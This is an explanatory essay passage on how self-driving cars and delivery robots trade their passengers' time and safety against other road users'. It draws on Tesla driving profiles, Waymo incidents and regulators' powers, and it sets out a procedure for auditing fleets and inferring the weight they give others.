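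When it has to choose between its passenger and pedestrians, however, the hybrid does exactly what the egoistic car does. Approval roughly doubled because the description also mentioned saving the greater number, or perhaps because every participant saw the hybrid last. A regulator who asked the public which algorithm it wanted could get very different answers depending on the wording.

### Driving styles already on sale

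Owners can already buy a rough version of the knob for ordinary driving. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five speed profiles for the Model S. The default, Sloth, stays under the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes, Standard matches the flow of traffic, Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max goes further than Hurry in both. According to Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a third-party copy of Tesla's release notes, more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds, and the driver remains responsible for the car's speed.

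None of these descriptions mentions other road users, but a profile can affect them without changing any number that refers to them. A planner's choice depends only on the ratio between the weight on the car's own costs and the weight on other people's. If a profile doubles the weight on the passenger's time and changes nothing else, it affects trade-offs over delay in the same way as halving the weight on others. In the merge example, a car whose weight on others drops from 1 to 0.5 starts cutting in on the other driver. Over ten such merges, its passenger saves 30 seconds and other drivers lose an extra 40.

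Speed also adds danger. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 13 m/s (47 km/h), the car stops with almost 8 metres to spare. At 17 m/s (61 km/h), it hits the pedestrian at 5 m/s. The higher speed saves the passenger 18 seconds per kilometre.

Slow profiles affect other people too. A car that drives at 45 km/h where traffic would otherwise flow at 50 adds 8 seconds per kilometre to the journey of everyone stuck behind it. So Sloth isn't necessarily the considerate choice on a busy road.

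In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, was seeking information from Tesla about Mad Max (Claims Journal, 2025). Some drivers had written on social media that it could exceed speed limits. The agency said the human behind the wheel was "fully responsible for driving the vehicle". Earlier that month, it had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving, after 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those reports cover the whole system, so they don't show that Mad Max is more dangerous than the other profiles.

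Holding the driver responsible settles whom the police should fine, but not whether Tesla should offer the setting. It also doesn't work for a robotaxi, whose passenger isn't driving. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. The file contains four reports, three of them from social media, about a fleet of roughly 1,000 vehicles, and lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA opened the file to decide whether to grant the petition, so the file is not a finding that the robotaxis speed.

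Regulators have intervened in driving profiles before. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* reported that two of Tesla's three earlier profiles, Average and Assertive but not Chill, let the car roll through stop signs illegally. In early 2022, after NHTSA raised the matter, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable rolling stops. The available profiles also vary by country. The Driven's test of the June 2026 Australian release listed only Sloth, Chill, Standard and Hurry.

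### Dividing the decision

Passengers have a good claim to control what mainly affects them, such as how sharply the car accelerates on an empty road. They have a much weaker claim to decide how long somebody else should wait, since that person could equally claim to decide how long the passengers should wait.

Manufacturers understand the software best, but they sell it to the people inside the car. Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to push manufacturers to put passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians'. Fleet operators have somewhat better incentives because they need a city's goodwill and their cars often get stuck in the traffic they cause. But an operator that saves 30 seconds on each of 30 trips a day gains 15 minutes, which may be enough for another fare.

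Of the candidates for setting the weights, only the state has to answer to pedestrians and other drivers as well as passengers. But laws are slow to change and hard to turn into software. In a book that Hölzer reviews, Paulo and Kirchmair argue that regulation "needs to talk to code". Hölzer agrees, but thinks they leave out the engineer's side of the problem. He argues for braking instead of swerving as the default in a crash, partly because of limits on what real cars can do.

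Manufacturers could easily evade a law that required "a weight of at least 1", because the effect of a weight depends on the units, as it did in Poots's formula. The state would do better to limit the burdens that cars actually impose and leave the formula to the manufacturer. Passengers could then choose any driving style that stayed within the limits. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) also argues for a hybrid of personal and mandatory settings. However, limits on burdens are useful only if someone measures the burdens.

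### Counts and anecdotes

Most public evidence about how robots and robotaxis treat other people consists of crash records and stories. Both are useful, but neither shows how often these machines delay people.

Waymo confirmed to The Wall Street Journal that it moved towards more assertive driving in 2025, so that change is well established. The individual manoeuvres in the report are anecdotes, which show what a Waymo car can do but not how many more drivers now have to brake for one.

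A better count comes from Austin's school district, which recorded 19 occasions in autumn 2025 when a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus. In December the company recalled the software on about 3,000 cars. Nineteen cases are enough to show that the fault recurred, but to compare Waymo with human drivers, the district would also need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered.

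On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that some had waited for remote staff to confirm it was safe to go, and that these confirmation requests had piled up. The 7,000 crossings are relevant, but we can't weigh them against the stalls without knowing how long each stall lasted and how many people were stuck behind it.

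San Francisco's fire department also kept count, logging more than 50 cases of robotaxis getting in its way by August 2023, when both Cruise and Waymo were operating there. That record is three years old and includes a company that no longer runs robotaxis, so it is a poor guide to today's rate. But it shows that a public body can collect this kind of evidence without the operator's help.

The evidence on delivery robots is mainly anecdotal. Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, described in 2019 how a Starship robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed while she was still in the road and the lights were about to change. In September 2025, a video from West Hollywood showed a Serve Robotics robot repeatedly getting in the way of a man on a mobility scooter. Two incidents can't show how common the problem is, but they do show a burden that average delay would not capture, because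 most pedestrians can step around a robot that leaves a wheelchair user stuck in the road.

### A procedure for checking a fleet

An outside judge could check a fleet in seven steps.

1. List everyone the machine affects, including people behind the vehicle it delays and people who can't easily go round it.
2. State the baseline. On the road this would normally be what each party was entitled to do under right-of-way rules.
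3. For each encounter, log the delay to each party, any braking harder than a fixed limit such as 4 m/s², and any near miss, defined in advance by distance or time to collision.
4. Record human drivers at the same places and times of day, and compare the two per encounter.
5. Estimate the weight on others that the machine's choices imply.
6. Compare the burdens on different groups, such as wheelchair users and other pedestrians.
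7. Repeat the check after each major software update and in each new city.

Road checks can miss rare events that cause much of the delay to others. Suppose a robotaxi stalls once in every 10,000 encounters and holds up 60 vehicles for 90 seconds each. That adds up to 90 minutes of delay, or an average of 0.54 seconds per encounter. If an ordinary encounter delays other people by 1 second, a judge who watched 500 encounters and saw no stall would miss about a third of the total delay.

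Comparing the fleet with human drivers controls for location, but human driving isn't a sufficient standard, as the racial bias among drivers in Portland shows. Hölzer points out that fewer crashes overall can still mean more danger for people outside vehicles, so the judge should report results for each group as well as the total. He also warns against assuming that a car that drives well in one environment will drive well in another, so the last step includes new cities.

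Suppose a test for differences between groups finds that a fleet of delivery robots delays 60 of 400 wheelchair users (15%) and 40 of 400 other pedestrians (10%) by more than ten seconds. If the robots treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. With the same percentages but only 100 people in each group, it would arise more than a quarter of the time. The judge should also compare people in the same places, because wheelchair users may spend more of their journey near kerb ramps. If the ramps explained the gap, it would still matter, but the remedy would be to keep robots off ramps rather than to change how they recognise people.

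The company's own logs are the best source for what its car did, but they can miss effects on other people. A car that drives off after blocking a junction no longer records the queue it leaves behind. Street cameras can fill that gap, but using them requires protecting the privacy of the people they film.

### Inferring a weight from behaviour

If a car repeatedly delays others by 5 seconds to save itself 3, its weight on their time can't be more than 0.6, because 5 times any larger number would exceed 3. Cases where it gives way set a lower limit by the same reasoning. The table shows invented observations.

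| Car's choice | Effect on the car | Effect on others | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes in | saves 3 s | lose 5 s | at most 0.6 |
| Pushes in | saves 4 s | lose 5 s | at most 0.8 |
| Gives way | loses 2 s | save 5 s | at least 0.4 |
| Gives way | loses 1 s | save 4 s | at least 0.25 |

Together these choices imply a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Real observations will rarely fit so neatly. If the car also gave up 4 seconds to save someone else 5, its weight would have to be at least 0.8, and no single number would fit all five choices. The judge can then estimate the weight that fits best by assuming that the car is more likely to give way the better the trade. With two options, the exponential rule that Ozkan and Ma used for human drivers becomes

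chance of giving way = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (w × others' saving − own loss)))

where w is the weight on others and k measures how consistently the car picks the lower total. At the point where the car gives way half the time, the two sides are equal. If that happens when giving way costs the car 3 seconds and saves others 5, the estimated weight is 0.6.

The estimate depends on knowing what else the car could have done. In the merge example, cutting in instead of taking the larger gap saves the car 3 seconds and costs the driver an extra 4, which implies a weight of at most 0.75. If the larger gap didn't exist and the only alternative was to wait, cutting in would save 7 seconds at a cost of 5, and the weight could be as high as 1.4. A camera above the road may show a gap that the car's sensors couldn't detect.

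The car also acts on forecasts. If it predicted that the other driver would lose only 1 second, cutting in to save 3 would be consistent with a weight of up to 3, even though the driver actually lost 5. The driver loses the same 5 seconds whether the forecast or the weight is at fault, but in this case the company would need to fix the forecast, not the weight.

Other parts of the cost function can make a car look courteous. A car that waits 4 seconds to save someone else 1 second seems to give that person's time a weight of at least 4, but it may be waiting only because it can't confirm that the gap is safe. A car that stops at a red light is obeying a hard limit, so its stop is not evidence of the weight it gives other people's time. The judge should leave out choices that the law or a safety rule dictated, and be wary of inferring a weight from very cautious ones.

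These problems are worse for planners that learned from data. The software may contain no number for the judge to recover, and the implied weight can vary by situation. For example, a planner might behave as if the weight were 0.5 in merges and 2 at crosswalks. The judge should report the two weights separately, because their average would describe neither situation. Learned weights can be unstable even in an explicit formula, as they were when Sun and colleagues added the courtesy term.

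A tester with access to the software can replay one scene in simulation, moving the other driver slightly closer each time, to find the point at which the car stops pushing in. This works better than watching the car on the road because everything else stays constant, and the tester can see the planner's forecasts and, in many systems, the options it considered. But the result describes the car's behaviour only in that scene, and a software update may change it.

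An implied weight is therefore most useful as a warning. If hundreds of merges with a safe gap available suggest that a car gives other people's time a tenth of the weight it gives its passenger's, the company should have to explain why. A smaller shortfall, such as an estimate of 0.8 where the judge hoped for 1, may come from the method. In either case, measured delays and near misses are better evidence, because they don't depend on guessing why the car acted as it did.

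### Who can demand the evidence

In the United States, NHTSA can require manufacturers to hand over information, investigate possible safety defects and order recalls. A standing order that it issued in 2021 and amended in 2025 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. It doesn't require them to report every delay or near miss, and pavement robots largely fall outside it because it covers motor vehicles. NHTSA would also find it hard to treat delay alone as a defect, since it can order a recall only for a safety risk or a breach of a vehicle standard.

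States control who may operate on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars and can suspend them, as it did with Cruise in 2023. In 2025 it proposed rules that would make companies report hard braking and immobilised vehicles, which is much closer to the information a judge needs. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Delivery robots mostly come under state and city rules, so a city could require companies to report blocked pavements as a condition of their permits, unless state law prevents it.

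In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government can demand information from that company, penalise it and withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. The Act also requires the government to monitor how automated vehicles perform in general and to publish reports. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

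The EU's 2022 approval rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-critical events to the authorities. Approval authorities can also ask for access to a vehicle's software and algorithms, which they would need to replay scenes.

Germany goes furthest on near misses. Its Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of an autonomous vehicle to store data such as speed, acceleration and position when there is a crash, a near-crash or an unplanned swerve, and to send them to the Federal Motor Transport Authority on request. The authority could use these records to check how often a fleet nearly hits cyclists. It would probably still have to put a person or a camera beside the road to find out how long the cars keep cyclists waiting.
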